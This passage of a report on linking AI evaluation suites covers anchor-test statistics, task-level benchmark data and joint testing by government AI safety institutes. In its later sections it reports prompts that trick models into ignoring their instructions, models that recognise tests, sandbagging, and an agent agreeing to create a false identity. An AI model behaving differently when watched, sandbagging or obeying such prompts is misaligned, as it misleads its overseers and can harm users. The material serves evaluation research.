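Real data mostly favour anchors of medium difficulty. *The Effects of Different Types of Anchor Tests on Observed Score Equating* (Liu, Sinharay and colleagues, 2009) found that these anchors generally gave more accurate results than a miniature test, except at the top and bottom of the scale. Two 2011 studies with data from the SAT, the American college admissions test, supported the same design, according to a review in *Impacts of Differences in Group Abilities and Anchor Test Features* (Laukaityte and Wiberg, 2024). The exception would matter for a safety threshold that only the strongest models reach, because the most important comparison would then be at the top of the scale, where medium-difficulty anchors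 are weakest.

Laukaityte and Wiberg also ran a simulation based on Sweden's college admissions test. Two groups of 2,000 simulated test-takers each took an 80-question test and a 40-question anchor. The researchers varied the spread of difficulty among the anchor questions and repeated each case 500 times. The table shows the average bias in points out of 80, with the range across three linking techniques.

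| Range of anchor difficulty | Groups of equal ability | One group abler by half a standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Half as wide | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1.6 to 3.3 |
| Baseline | 0.5 to 0.6 | 2.6 to 4.1 |
| One and a half times as wide | 1.9 to 3.6 | 3.2 to 4.6 |

A wider range of difficulty made the bias worse both when the groups were equally able and when one was more able. A narrower range also made it worse for equally able groups, but reduced it when one group was more able. The case of unequal groups is more relevant for most links, because anchors are meant to correct for differences in ability. However, none of the three techniques uses the Rasch or two-parameter model, and Laukaityte and Wiberg expect methods based on such models to be less sensitive to differences between groups.

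The two-parameter model gives a separate reason to match the anchors to the examinees. If an anchor separates strong from weak examinees more sharply in one group than in the other, the linking error can increase. Robitzsch shows that this extra error disappears when the anchors' average difficulty equals the second group's average ability. This match is hard to arrange for examinees who improve quickly, because anchors of medium difficulty for one generation will be easy for the next.

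An anchor's length can serve a purpose other than precision. The anchor in the Swedish test has 40 questions, the same number as every other part, so that candidates cannot tell which part is the anchor. To protect the questions, the organisers give each anchor to only about 2,000 of the 40,000 to 75,000 people who take the test.

### Fewer anchors of better quality

Pibal and Cesnik argue that a few stable anchors can be better than many unstable ones. Their evidence comes from an English reading test for Austrian pupils in grades 6 and 7. To put its results on the scale of a national grade 8 test, they included five questions from the older pupils' test, which 168 of the younger pupils answered. They then measured how far each question's difficulty had moved from its known value, in logits:

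| Anchor | Original difficulty | Displacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.23 | +0.94 |
| 2 | 2.11 | −0.79 |
| 3 | −0.91 | +0.08 |
| 4 | −0.27 | +0.07 |
| 5 | 0.57 | −0.38 |

The easiest question had become harder and the hardest had become easier, which fits the case for anchors of medium difficulty. Pibal and Cesnik dropped both questions and repeated the analysis with the other three. The model then explained slightly more of the variation in pupils' answers, 49.8% compared with 48.7% before.

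By the formula, a smaller block has a lower linking error than a larger one if the spread of its shifts, τ, is small enough. Ten anchors give the same linking error as 40 if their τ is half as large. Three anchors give a lower error than five only if their τ is more than 23% smaller. If we treat the displacements as the shifts, their standard deviation fell by 59%, from 0.64 logits to 0.26. The linking error fell from 0.29 to 0.15, so on these figures the smaller block was about twice as precise.

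That improvement comes partly from choosing the anchors after seeing the results. Removing the two most extreme values from any set of five reduces the standard deviation, even if all five questions are equally trustworthy and the extremes are due to chance. The formula also assumes a random sample of anchors, and these three were not chosen at random. A standard deviation based on three values is also very uncertain. After allowing for this uncertainty, the 95% margin of error is about 0.65 logits with three anchors and 0.80 with five, a much smaller advantage than it first appeared. A fair test would try the same three questions on new pupils.

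Dropping the two anchors hardly changed the link. The average difficulty of the test's questions moved by only 0.04 logits, because the anchors' large displacements were in opposite directions and mostly cancelled out. Dropping only the first anchor would have moved the average displacement from about −0.02 to −0.26. Removing a bad anchor can therefore make a link worse when another bad anchor was offsetting it, and the risk is greatest in a small block, where each question has a large weight.

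Pibal and Cesnik also warn that many anchors may all drift in the same direction. This is a real danger, but a small block has no protection against it either. They suggest that a single stable anchor would be enough in the extreme case. According to the formula, this is true if τ is known to be close to zero, but it takes at least two anchors to find that out, because τ measures how much anchors disagree. Pibal and Cesnik describe their three anchors as a demonstration and recommend more for high-stakes tests.

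Wolkowitz and Davis-Becker, in *Evaluating Common Item Block Options when Faced with Practical Constraints*, suggest that using every question two versions of a professional licensing or certification examination share may be better than selecting a smaller block. They also found that the shared questions may not have to match the whole examination's content and difficulty exactly, if the examination measures a single ability. A designer who wants anchors that are both good and numerous could write more than the formula requires, decide in advance on the rules for discarding them, and report the link with and without the discarded ones.

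## How many anchors for AI models: evidence from task-level results

To apply the formula for linking error to AI, designers need to know how much a task's difficulty varies from one model to another. That requires task-level results, which show which tasks each of many models solved, but developers usually publish only averages. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes task-level data as rare, although its shared database of evaluation results covered 22,235 models by May 2026.

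### Eight safety benchmarks and 192 models

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested up to 192 chat models on eight public benchmarks. (Item response theory is the family of methods that includes the Rasch and two-parameter models.) Five of the benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests. The other three cover harmless requests that look harmful, health questions where the harm depends on context, and truthfulness. The researchers collected one answer from each model to each item and scored it pass or fail. They dropped items that had no usable answers or on which every model got the same result, which left 5,067 of the 5,255 items.

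The researchers fitted the two-parameter model to each benchmark separately, because some items discriminated about ten times as sharply as others in the same benchmark. Even 192 models were too few to measure discrimination well. When they split the models in half and used one half to pick the 25 sharpest items, those items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench in the other half. Adding a statistical penalty for extreme values raised these figures to 68% and 76%. Two developers with a handful of models between them could not estimate discrimination at all, so they would have to take the values from a larger panel or use the Rasch model.

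The eight benchmarks measure more than one ability. Among the 134 models with complete scores, one common factor explained 47% of the variation in ability, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, though they are confident only that there are at least two. Models with high scores on HarmBench tended to have high scores on SORRY-Bench, another test of refusing harmful requests (a correlation of 0.89), and low scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests. When the researchers averaged these three benchmarks, 25 items reproduced the models' ranking with a correlation of 0.79. After they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard score so that all three pointed the same way, the correlation rose to 0.96.

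A shared block would therefore need a separate set of anchors for each ability. A benchmark's name is a poor guide to the ability it measures. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. Capability benchmarks for different concepts, such as knowledge and reasoning, agreed with each other about as well as those for the same concept.

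### How few items recover a full score

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues then built a fixed test of 25 items for each of the three abilities. They chose the items using three-quarters of the models and tested them on the remaining quarter, repeating this with 20 random splits. The table compares these tests with random sets of the same size. Errors are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Ability | Error, chosen items | Error, random items | Rank correlation, chosen | Rank correlation, random |
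|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

An adaptive test, which picks each item based on the model's earlier answers, needed even fewer items. With about ten, it reproduced the rankings on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94, and its errors were 18–34% lower than with ten random items. The advantage shrank as the tests grew, and with 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

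These results are encouraging, but 25 anchors may not be enough to link two developers' suites. The short tests predicted scores on the benchmarks they came from, using data on well over a hundred other models. A plain average of 25 random tasks, each solved half the time, would have a standard error of 0.10. Even the random sets in the table did better than that, probably in part because the researchers knew how short and full scores were related in the other models, which developers would not know at first for a new secret block.

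The benchmarks also mostly measure whether a model refuses a dangerous task, not whether it could carry one out. Each answer was a single reply of at most 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words, without tools. The results are therefore weak evidence about tasks in which a model works for hours on a computer network, and they do not show that the same items would suit future models.

### How much models differ from task to task

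Models with nearly equal total scores can succeed on quite different tasks. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,348 models' answers to 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tests. Two of the larger models differed by only seven correct answers, but one was better at putting adjectives in order and the other at logical deduction.

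Some of the differences had little to do with the subject. Two small models scored 109 and 113 out of 250 on questions about humorous changes to names. One scored about 30 percentage points higher than the other when the correct answer was option A, and the other scored about 35 points higher when it was option C. A bias toward one letter affects every anchor with that correct answer, so it doesn't average out as independent shifts would. Designers can spread the correct answers evenly over the letters. They can also score the text of each option instead of its letter, which weakened the pattern in tests by Luo and colleagues.

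*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) directly measured task-by-model interaction for agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps and uses tools. It analysed 29,923 runs by 54 models on 1,117 tasks from nine benchmarks in areas such as web browsing, programming and customer service. The analysis split the variation in the log odds of success into parts due to models, tasks, benchmarks, scaffolds and combinations of these. A scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions.

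The interaction between task and model had a standard deviation of 0.88 logits (95% interval 0.75 to 1.01), compared with 0.78 for the models' general abilities. On any one task, a model's particular strengths and weaknesses therefore mattered about as much as its general ability.

The 0.88 figure depends on the estimation method. In individual benchmarks, this interaction accounted for 1–11% of the variation under the main method and 40–57% under a method with weaker assumptions. The second method doesn't separate out chance variation, so its estimate is probably too high, and Hardy and colleagues treat it as an upper bound. Few combinations of task, model and scaffold had more than one run, which makes it hard to distinguish effects that would persist across runs from chance.

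### Two models and 20 anchors

Suppose Models A and B each solve 20 anchors about half the time. Each model has its own interaction with each anchor, with a standard deviation of σ, so the difference between the two models on one anchor has a variance of 2σ². With σ at 0.88, the linking error for 20 anchors is 0.28 logits. The interval for σ, 0.75 to 1.01, gives linking errors of 0.24 to 0.32 logits.

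Luck in the individual runs adds a second error. A single pass-or-fail result on a task with a 50% success rate has a variance of 1 / (0.5 × 0.5), or 4, on the logit scale. For two models with *r* runs on each of *n* anchors, the variance is 8 / (*n* × *r*). The total is:

error² = 2σ² / *n* + 8 / (*n* × *r*)

| Anchors | Runs of each | Error from interaction | Error from luck | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
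| 20 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 80 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| 80 | 10 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Quadrupling the number of anchors halves both errors, while extra runs reduce only the error from luck. In the first worked example, A was 0.81 logits ahead of B. With 20 anchors and one run of each, the 95% margin of error is about 1.35 logits, so the test could not show which model is more capable. Ten runs of each anchor reduce the margin to 0.67, which is enough to show that A is ahead but not by how much. Spreading the same 200 runs over 200 different anchors would reduce the margin to 0.43, but would require ten times as many secret tasks.

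Real errors would probably be larger. If the 20 anchors came in four groups of five related tasks, and half the interaction variance was shared by tasks in the same group, the linking error would rise from 0.28 to 0.48 logits.

Scaffolds are a bigger problem. Hardy and colleagues found that the interaction between task and scaffold had a standard deviation of 1.03 logits, slightly more than the interaction between task and model. If each developer ran the anchors in its own scaffold, the linking error for 20 anchors would rise to about 0.43. A scaffold can also help one model more than another across a whole benchmark, and adding anchors does not remove that effect. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, an unlimited supply of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the models' ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

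These low figures apply to rankings of the underlying models. Rankings of complete systems (a model plus its scaffold) had reliabilities of 0.935 or more. Developers who share a block would have to decide which of the two to compare. To compare underlying models, they should run every model in the same few scaffolds before adding more anchors.

### Linking through models instead of tasks

Analysts can link two task suites that have no tasks in common by running the same models on both. If one model solves 60% of the first suite and 40% of the second, the second is 0.81 logits harder for that model.

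Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, used this method on five public benchmarks with results from more than 3,000 models. Calibrating all of a benchmark's items together would have taken too much computing, so they divided the items into subsets of at least 100 and calibrated each separately. Because every model had answered every item, they could put the subsets on one scale by matching the average and spread of the models' estimated abilities. Adaptive tests of 30 to 89 items per benchmark then gave ability estimates close to those from all the items. On HellaSwag, which tests common-sense inference, 41 of about 5,600 items gave an average error of 0.157 on a scale where most models lie between −3 and 3.

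Developers would have far fewer models in common, but even a few would help. Suppose five models each take two blocks of 20 tasks, with ten runs per task. If σ is again 0.88 and the models' interactions are independent, the error in the estimated difference in difficulty between the blocks is about 0.15 logits, compared with 0.34 for one model. Closely related models would reduce the error less, because they share strengths and weaknesses. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Cartography* that many entries on a public leaderboard are variants of a few base models, which makes results based on them look more precise than they are.

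Open-weight models would be convenient to test on both developers' suites because anyone can download them. Each developer could run them on its own computers and publish only the scores, so no task would have to leave the company. The models would need to be capable enough to solve a fair share of the tasks in each suite.

It is even possible to link benchmarks without task-level results. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale using 1,324 average scores, about a fifth of all possible pairs of model and benchmark. Their formula resembles the two-parameter model, with a whole benchmark in place of a single task:

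logit of average score = slope × (capability − difficulty)

This lets researchers use existing results and compare models released years apart. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variation on average. But the formula treats capability as a single number, and some models' results didn't fit that pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while some Gemini models did the opposite.

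An analyst who sees only average scores also cannot find and remove a leaked or faulty task. Some of the scores came from different scaffolds, and differences in testing software can change scores substantially. Batzner and colleagues cite reported scores of 63.7% and 48.8% for LLaMA 65B on the same benchmark, a difference of 0.61 logits. Ho and colleagues think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had yet done well on them. Thresholds for dangerous capabilities are often at levels of difficulty where few models have yet done well.

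### Anchors that nearly every model passes or fails

Under the Rasch model, one run of a task gives *p* × (1 − *p*) units of information, where *p* is the model's chance of success. This is 0.25 at a 50% chance, 0.0475 at 95% and 0.0099 at 99%. One run of a task that the model solves half the time therefore gives as much information as about five runs of a task it solves 95% of the time, or 25 runs of one it solves 99% of the time. If A and B each solved 20 anchors 95% of the time, the error from luck with one run of each would be 1.45 logits instead of 0.63. Each model would also have a 36% chance of solving all 20, in which case its results would set no upper limit on its ability.

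For this reason, Li and colleagues discarded items that more than 95% of models answered correctly. Tasks that no model can solve are equally uninformative, but they may become useful later, so a custodian could keep them in reserve. The Harbor Index, a set of 82 difficult agentic tasks that *Agent Evaluation Reliability* also analysed, includes at least six that no tested combination of model and scaffold solved.

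As models improve, their scores on an anchor task move from near the minimum to near the maximum. Ho and colleagues write that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, meaning that the best models' scores get close to the maximum. They estimated that the capability of the best models was rising by 0.55 units a year in 2025, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. One unit is one logit on WinoGrande, an older language test, but scores on other benchmarks can rise more or less steeply with capability.

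Suppose that scores on an anchor block rise four times as steeply as on WinoGrande, so that the best model gains 2.2 logits a year. A block that it solves half the time today would then lose most of its value for comparing the best models within a year:

| Time | Best model's success rate | Information compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 100% |
| 6 months | 75% | 75% |
| 1 year | 90% | 36% |
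| 2 years | 99% | 5% |

Starting with harder anchors would keep the block useful for longer. If the best model solved 25% at first, it would reach 50% after six months and 75% after a year, and the information would stay at or above three-quarters of the maximum over that year. Faster progress would shorten all these periods. Under the same assumption about steepness, the ten best models in 2025 were within about 0.8 logits of each other. Twenty anchors with ten runs each could have distinguished the first from the tenth, but not most of the models between them.

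A new block has to be linked to the old one, or their scores won't be on the same scale. The custodian could link them by running the same saved models on both. With five independent models, each renewal would add an error of about 0.15 logits, which would accumulate to about 0.31 logits after four renewals. Developers would have to keep the older models and their scaffolds working.

*Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) describes a way to track this error when some items stay in the bank. It calibrates each period separately, then links the periods repeatedly, each time with a different plausible set of item values, so that every item's estimate reflects the uncertainty in the link. The shared items need to be stable only as a group. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes a Rasch-calibrated set of anchors that works for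 models within the range of the original panel. When a model falls outside that range, the system generates new items near the limit of the model's ability and adds them to the scale. For hazardous tasks, a person would presumably have to check each new item before use, which would slow the process.

### Twenty long tasks or hundreds of short ones

Agentic anchors cost more to run than questions, but they aren't always expensive. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) puts the average cost of running one agent on SWE-bench Verified at $350 to $500, or $0.70 to $1.00 for each of its 500 tasks. Running the nine benchmarks in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* cost more than $47,000 in total, about $1.57 per run. At that price, running each of 20 anchors ten times would cost about $310 per model. Tasks that take a model many hours might cost far more. At $100 per run, the same test would cost $20,000 per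 model.

The best number of runs depends on how these costs compare with the cost of writing the tasks. For anchors that models solve about half the time, with σ at 0.88, the formula for total error implies that the cheapest way to reach a given precision is roughly:

runs per anchor = 2.3 × √(cost of writing one anchor / cost of running it once on every model)

If a long anchor costs $5,000 to write and $100 to run, and ten models will take it, the best number of runs is about five. For a short question that costs $200 to write and one cent to run, it is about 100. These estimates leave out the risk of leakage, which is a reason to write fewer anchors and run each one more often.

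Developers can also save money by running a subset of an existing suite. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) reports a selection method that used 60 of the 296 tasks in a programming benchmark to estimate a model's full success rate to within 0.8 percentage points, cutting the cost from $114 to $20. Hardy and colleagues repeatedly drew 15 random tasks from each of their nine benchmarks. The resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with the full ranking, and the same model came first in 83% of the draws. Both results show how well a subset matches its own benchmark, which is easier than linking two different suites. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) points out that subsets are harder to choose for agents than for chat models because there are fewer tasks and fewer fully tested agents to learn from.

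Short questions would be even cheaper anchors for agentic suites, but they may measure the wrong ability. According to *PACE* (2026), researchers have hardly begun to study whether cheap questions can reliably predict agentic results. The agentic data suggest that the error could be large. Even among the nine agentic benchmarks, a model's level on one benchmark differed from its general level by a standard deviation of 0.52 logits. Predicting the gap between two models on one benchmark from their gap on another involves four such differences, so the error is about 1.04 logits however many tasks each benchmark has. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 1.6. But 20 well-matched long anchors, with ten runs each, have an error of 0.34 logits, so they are probably a better use of money for agentic suites than any number of short questions. Short questions are still the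 better choice for suites made up of short questions, such as those on laboratory troubleshooting.

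## The same tasks in different hands: joint testing by government AI safety institutes

The error estimates for AI anchors assume that every developer runs the tasks the same way. Government institutes have tested how hard this is by running the same tasks on the same models and comparing their results.

The institutes belong to a network that nine countries and the European Union set up in November 2024. It began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its members completed a small joint testing pilot in time for their first meeting and two larger exercises in 2025.

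### One model in three institutes

In the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives their results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer:

| Institute | GSM8K | SQuAD2.0 | Prompt for SQuAD2.0 |
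|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, later 96.2% | 77.5% | Basic instructions, four examples |
| UK | 94.8% | 73.3% | Basic instructions, no examples |
| US | 96.4% | 82.7% | Detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning, no examples |

On GSM8K, all three institutes gave the same model eight solved problems as examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the US used the same eight problems, but Singapore's first score was 6.5 points lower than the US score, a difference of 1.1 logits. This is larger than the gap between Models A and B in the first worked example.

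The institutes found the cause by sharing their code and reading the model's answers together. They had set different limits on answer length, and their software extracted the final answer in different ways. A correct solution can count as wrong if the limit cuts it off or the software fails to find the answer. After the institutes fixed this, Singapore's score nearly matched the American one.

The institutes deliberately wrote different prompts for SQuAD2.0. The US institute spent extra time on its instructions and also asked for step-by-step reasoning. Its score was almost ten points higher than the UK's, but the comparison can't show which change helped more. Singapore and the UK both used basic instructions, so the four examples in Singapore's prompt may explain most of its 4.2-point lead over the UK.

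### Translations and graders

Nine members of the network took part in the second exercise, which tested whether the safeguards of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, worked in ten languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*). Singapore ran the prompts in every language, and Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems. An AI grader judged whether each response was acceptable, and people from the institutes then judged the same responses.

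Japan's team found that prompts designed to trick the models into ignoring their instructions succeeded against one model 26.3% of the time in English and 63.7% in Japanese. Against the other model, they succeeded 23% of the time in English and 33% in Japanese. The gap between the models was 0.18 logits in English and 1.27 in Japanese. Translating a prompt changes the task somewhat, so the wider gap in Japanese isn't purely a context effect, but it is a good reason to run anchors in one language.

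The grader mattered too. It disagreed with people most often in Japanese, on 18.9% of responses. The table shows how many of each model's responses to 400 Japanese prompts were acceptable:

| Judge | Model 1 | Model 2 | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 79.8% | 92.5% | 1.14 |
| AI grader | 89.8% | 97.3% | 1.40 |

Of the responses that people found unacceptable, the AI grader missed 40 of 81 from Model 1 and 19 of 30 from Model 2. Because it missed many from both, replacing people with the AI grader changed the gap between the models by only 0.26 logits. If one developer had used people and the other the AI grader, the gap could have been 0.34 or 2.20 logits, depending on which developer used which. People and the grader may disagree more than these figures show, because Japan's annotators could see the grader's verdicts.

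The exercise also had a cybersecurity part, described in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The UK ran Mistral Large on 40 tasks from the Cybench benchmark and on a set of questions from France. It used a temperature of one (a setting that controls how random the model's output is), a limit of 100 messages and ten attempts at each task. Because the institutes had agreed on the prompts beforehand, they had much less work reconciling results than in the pilot. But because only the UK ran these tests, they could not learn how much results would differ between institutes.

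### Changing one setting at a time

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report that the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open-weight models, E and F, on Cybench and on 79 easier cybersecurity tasks from a benchmark called Intercode. They started from the same settings: a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens, and tools for running system commands and Python programs. They then varied the settings:

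| Setting | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | From 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's Intercode score fell by about 39%, while Model F was much less sensitive |
| Token limit | Doubled to 5 million | Almost no extra successes |
| Attempts | From one to ten | The success rate became more certain up to about the fifth attempt |
| Tools | Removed either the Python tool or the command tools | Slightly fewer successes |
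| Prompts | Added two kinds of reasoning instructions | On Intercode, E fell from 67.5% to 62.0% and 62.8%, and F from 56.5% to 55.6% and 50.8% |

In a statistical analysis of all the variations, temperature was the only one of these settings with a significant effect, and only for Model E. The other changes may be due to chance. Seah and colleagues also warn that more capable models might make better use of a larger token budget. They pooled the three institutes' results, so the exercise provides evidence about the settings but not about differences between institutes.

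Model F's other settings, unlike Model E's, prevented it from choosing very unlikely words. Setting both models to the same temperature therefore didn't make their output equally random, which may be why only Model E got worse in the temperature test.

The number of attempts matters more if one success is enough to count a task as solved. On about half of the Intercode tasks (49% for E and 57% for F), some attempts succeeded and others failed. Such a task counts as fully solved if the developer scores only the best attempt, but partly solved if the developer averages all of them.

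The effect of one setting can also depend on another. When the institutes removed the Python tool, the models usually found another way to run Python, but on Intercode model E used about 13 times as many tokens and model F about 120 times as many. Under a much lower token limit, the missing tool might have caused many more failures.

Some failures came mostly from problems with the tasks or the test setup. One Intercode task needed a file from the internet, and both models failed it in all ten attempts, probably because the test computer could not connect to the site. Another task gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Error messages suggesting such problems appeared in 13% of Model E's failed attempts on Intercode and 40% of Model F's, although a better agent might have found a way around many of them.

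In the other half of the exercise, Singapore tested two more models on fraud and leaks of private information in nine languages. Two AI graders disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of the tasks, depending on the grader and the language. Korea varied the temperature for one of the models from 0 to 1 and found no significant effect. A setting that affects results for one model and set of tasks may therefore make little difference for another.

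### Test software as context

In a school test, the context of a question is mostly the other questions, the instructions and the time limit. The software that runs an AI test has a more direct influence, because it determines what text the model sees, which tools it can use, when it must stop and what counts as its answer. Because of this context effect, the task that needed a file from the internet would be easier in a suite with a working connection, even if its wording stayed the same.

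The effect can be added to the Rasch model:

logit P = ability − difficulty + general effect of the set-up + the set-up's extra effect on this model

If two models are tested with the same set-up, its general effect cancels when analysts subtract one result from the other, but any extra effect it has on each model does not. If each developer uses its own set-up, neither effect cancels.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool. The difference, 0.38 logits, is about twice the gap between the first and sixth of the leading models when all used the standard scaffold.

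Testing models with different scaffolds can even reverse their ranking. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with one scaffold and 34% with another, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. Sonnet was ahead with both scaffolds, but if one developer had run Sonnet with the second and another had run GPT-5 with the first, GPT-5 would have appeared 0.5 logits more capable.

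The effect is sometimes smaller. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organise scattered information, found that the choice of scaffold changed the scores of seven of the nine models by at most 2.3 points each. This was small compared with the differences between models, whose average scores differed by up to 27.2 points.

On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found that a model's scores typically ranged over 15.6 points across scaffolds, compared with 5.4 points for repeat submissions of the same model and scaffold. Hardy and colleagues measured how closely model rankings matched between two scaffolds and got values from 0.15 to 0.85 on different benchmarks, where 1 is a perfect match. Developers would therefore have to measure the effect of scaffolds directly on the anchor tasks.

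### What an anchor protocol would have to fix

In July 2026 the network published its first guidance on good practice, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It recommends that evaluators always score answers in a comparable way, but lets prompts and settings vary with the purpose of the test. It leaves out agents, which the network plans to give particular attention next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance and the joint exercises together suggest what a protocol for anchors would need to cover:

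| Part of the run | What to fix | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, provider, safeguards on or off | Providers can serve the same model with different capabilities |
| Prompt | Wording, examples and language | SQuAD2.0 scores differed by almost ten points |
| Tools | Scaffold version, programs and internet access | A missing connection can make a task nearly impossible |
| Budget | Tokens, time and reasoning effort | A limit can cut off a correct solution |
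| Sampling | Temperature and related settings | Model E did worse at high temperatures |
| Attempts | Number, and whether the average or the best counts | Half the Intercode tasks had mixed results |
| Grader | Rubric, grader, answer-reading software and rule for refusals | The AI grader missed many unacceptable responses |

A scaffold's name is not enough to identify it. *Coding Agents Have Converged* lists three submissions that used the same model and a scaffold of the same name but solved 198, 277 and 314 of 500 tasks. The scaffold had apparently changed between submissions.

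Written rules would not have prevented the GSM8K error, since the institutes thought they were using much the same method. A custodian could catch such errors by having every developer first run the same open-weight model on a set of practice tasks. With 40 tasks of medium difficulty and ten runs of each, chance would add an error of about 0.14 logits to the difference between two developers' results. The check would easily reveal a fault as large as Singapore's, but could miss one of 0.2 logits. Finding the cause would require reading the code and the model's answers, as the institutes did. The custodian might have to do this, since competing developers may not want to show these to each other.

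### One set-up for everyone, or the best for each

Testing every model with the same set-up can underestimate one that needs different prompts or tools. Model F had its highest success rate at a temperature of 0.55, while Model E did best at about 0.85 to 1.0, so any single temperature would have lowered the success rate of at least one of them. Claude Opus 4.5 would look weaker with the standard scaffold than in Claude Code. Underestimating a dangerous capability could lead a developer to use weaker safeguards than the model needs.

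Developers could instead report two results, one with the common set-up and one with the best set-up they can find. The pilot is a partial precedent because the institutes reported SQuAD2.0 results for several prompts rather than choosing one.

The two results would have different uses. Suppose Model B solves 40% of the anchors with the common set-up and 60% with its developer's best set-up, and solves 50% of its developer's own suite with that best set-up. The 40% is fairer for comparing B with other models under equal conditions, but the 60% is right for linking the suite to the anchors, because B took the suite with the same set-up. Using the 40% would make the suite look 0.81 logits easier than it is.

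Finding the best set-up takes effort, and a developer that would prefer a low score has little reason to make that effort. A developer can also tune its prompts too closely to the particular anchors. NAAIMES therefore recommends tuning prompts on one part of the task set, typically 70–80%, and using only the rest for the final result. Splitting a block of 20 anchors this way would leave only four to six for the link, so developers would need practice tasks that are not anchors.

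### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. In the third joint exercise, agents sometimes remarked that their surroundings were simulated. Seah and colleagues counted at least two such cases in 156 English tasks for one model (1.3%) and at least five for the other (3.2%).

These are informal minimum counts for two models from 2025, and the artificial tools made many of the tests recognisable as tests. The counts include only cases in which the model mentioned the simulation, so the true rate could be much higher. NAAIMES warns that a model can recognise a test without saying so, and that measuring this is still an open problem.

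At the observed rate, the effect on a link would be small. Suppose that Model A would normally solve 60% of the anchors, but recognises some as tests and fails all of those:

| Share of anchors recognised | Success rate | Error in A's estimated ability |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2% | 58.1% | −0.08 logits |
| 10% | 54% | −0.25 logits |
| 25% | 45% | −0.61 logits |

The error could also raise a model's score, because a model that treats a dangerous request as a test may refuse less often. One agent in the exercise agreed to create a false identity and described the task as a demonstration.

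As with sandbagging, the host suite's estimated difficulty would still be about right if recognition affected both sets of tasks equally. But anchors are more likely to stand out because different people wrote them. They may be longer than the tasks around them, have differently named files or come with their own tools.

A custodian could check whether the anchors stand out by mixing 20 of them with 180 of the developer's tasks and asking a model to pick the 20 that seem to come from another source. Guessing would find about two anchors, so a model that found ten would show that they do. Developers could then write their own tasks in the anchors' format. Rewriting the anchors to match each suite would hide them better, but the tasks would no longer be identical, and the custodian would have to check that the versions were still equally difficult.

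## Leaked and disclosed tasks: FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified

Anchors that blend into a developer's suite still become useless if the developer's models have already trained on them. Two well-known benchmarks faced this risk. FrontierMath's problems were secret, but one developer had access to most of them. SWE-bench Verified's tasks were public from the start.

### Who could see FrontierMath

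Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, in November 2024. Mathematicians wrote the problems specially for the benchmark, and Epoch kept nearly all of them unpublished so that models could not learn the answers. OpenAI had paid for the work, but many of the mathematicians did not know this.

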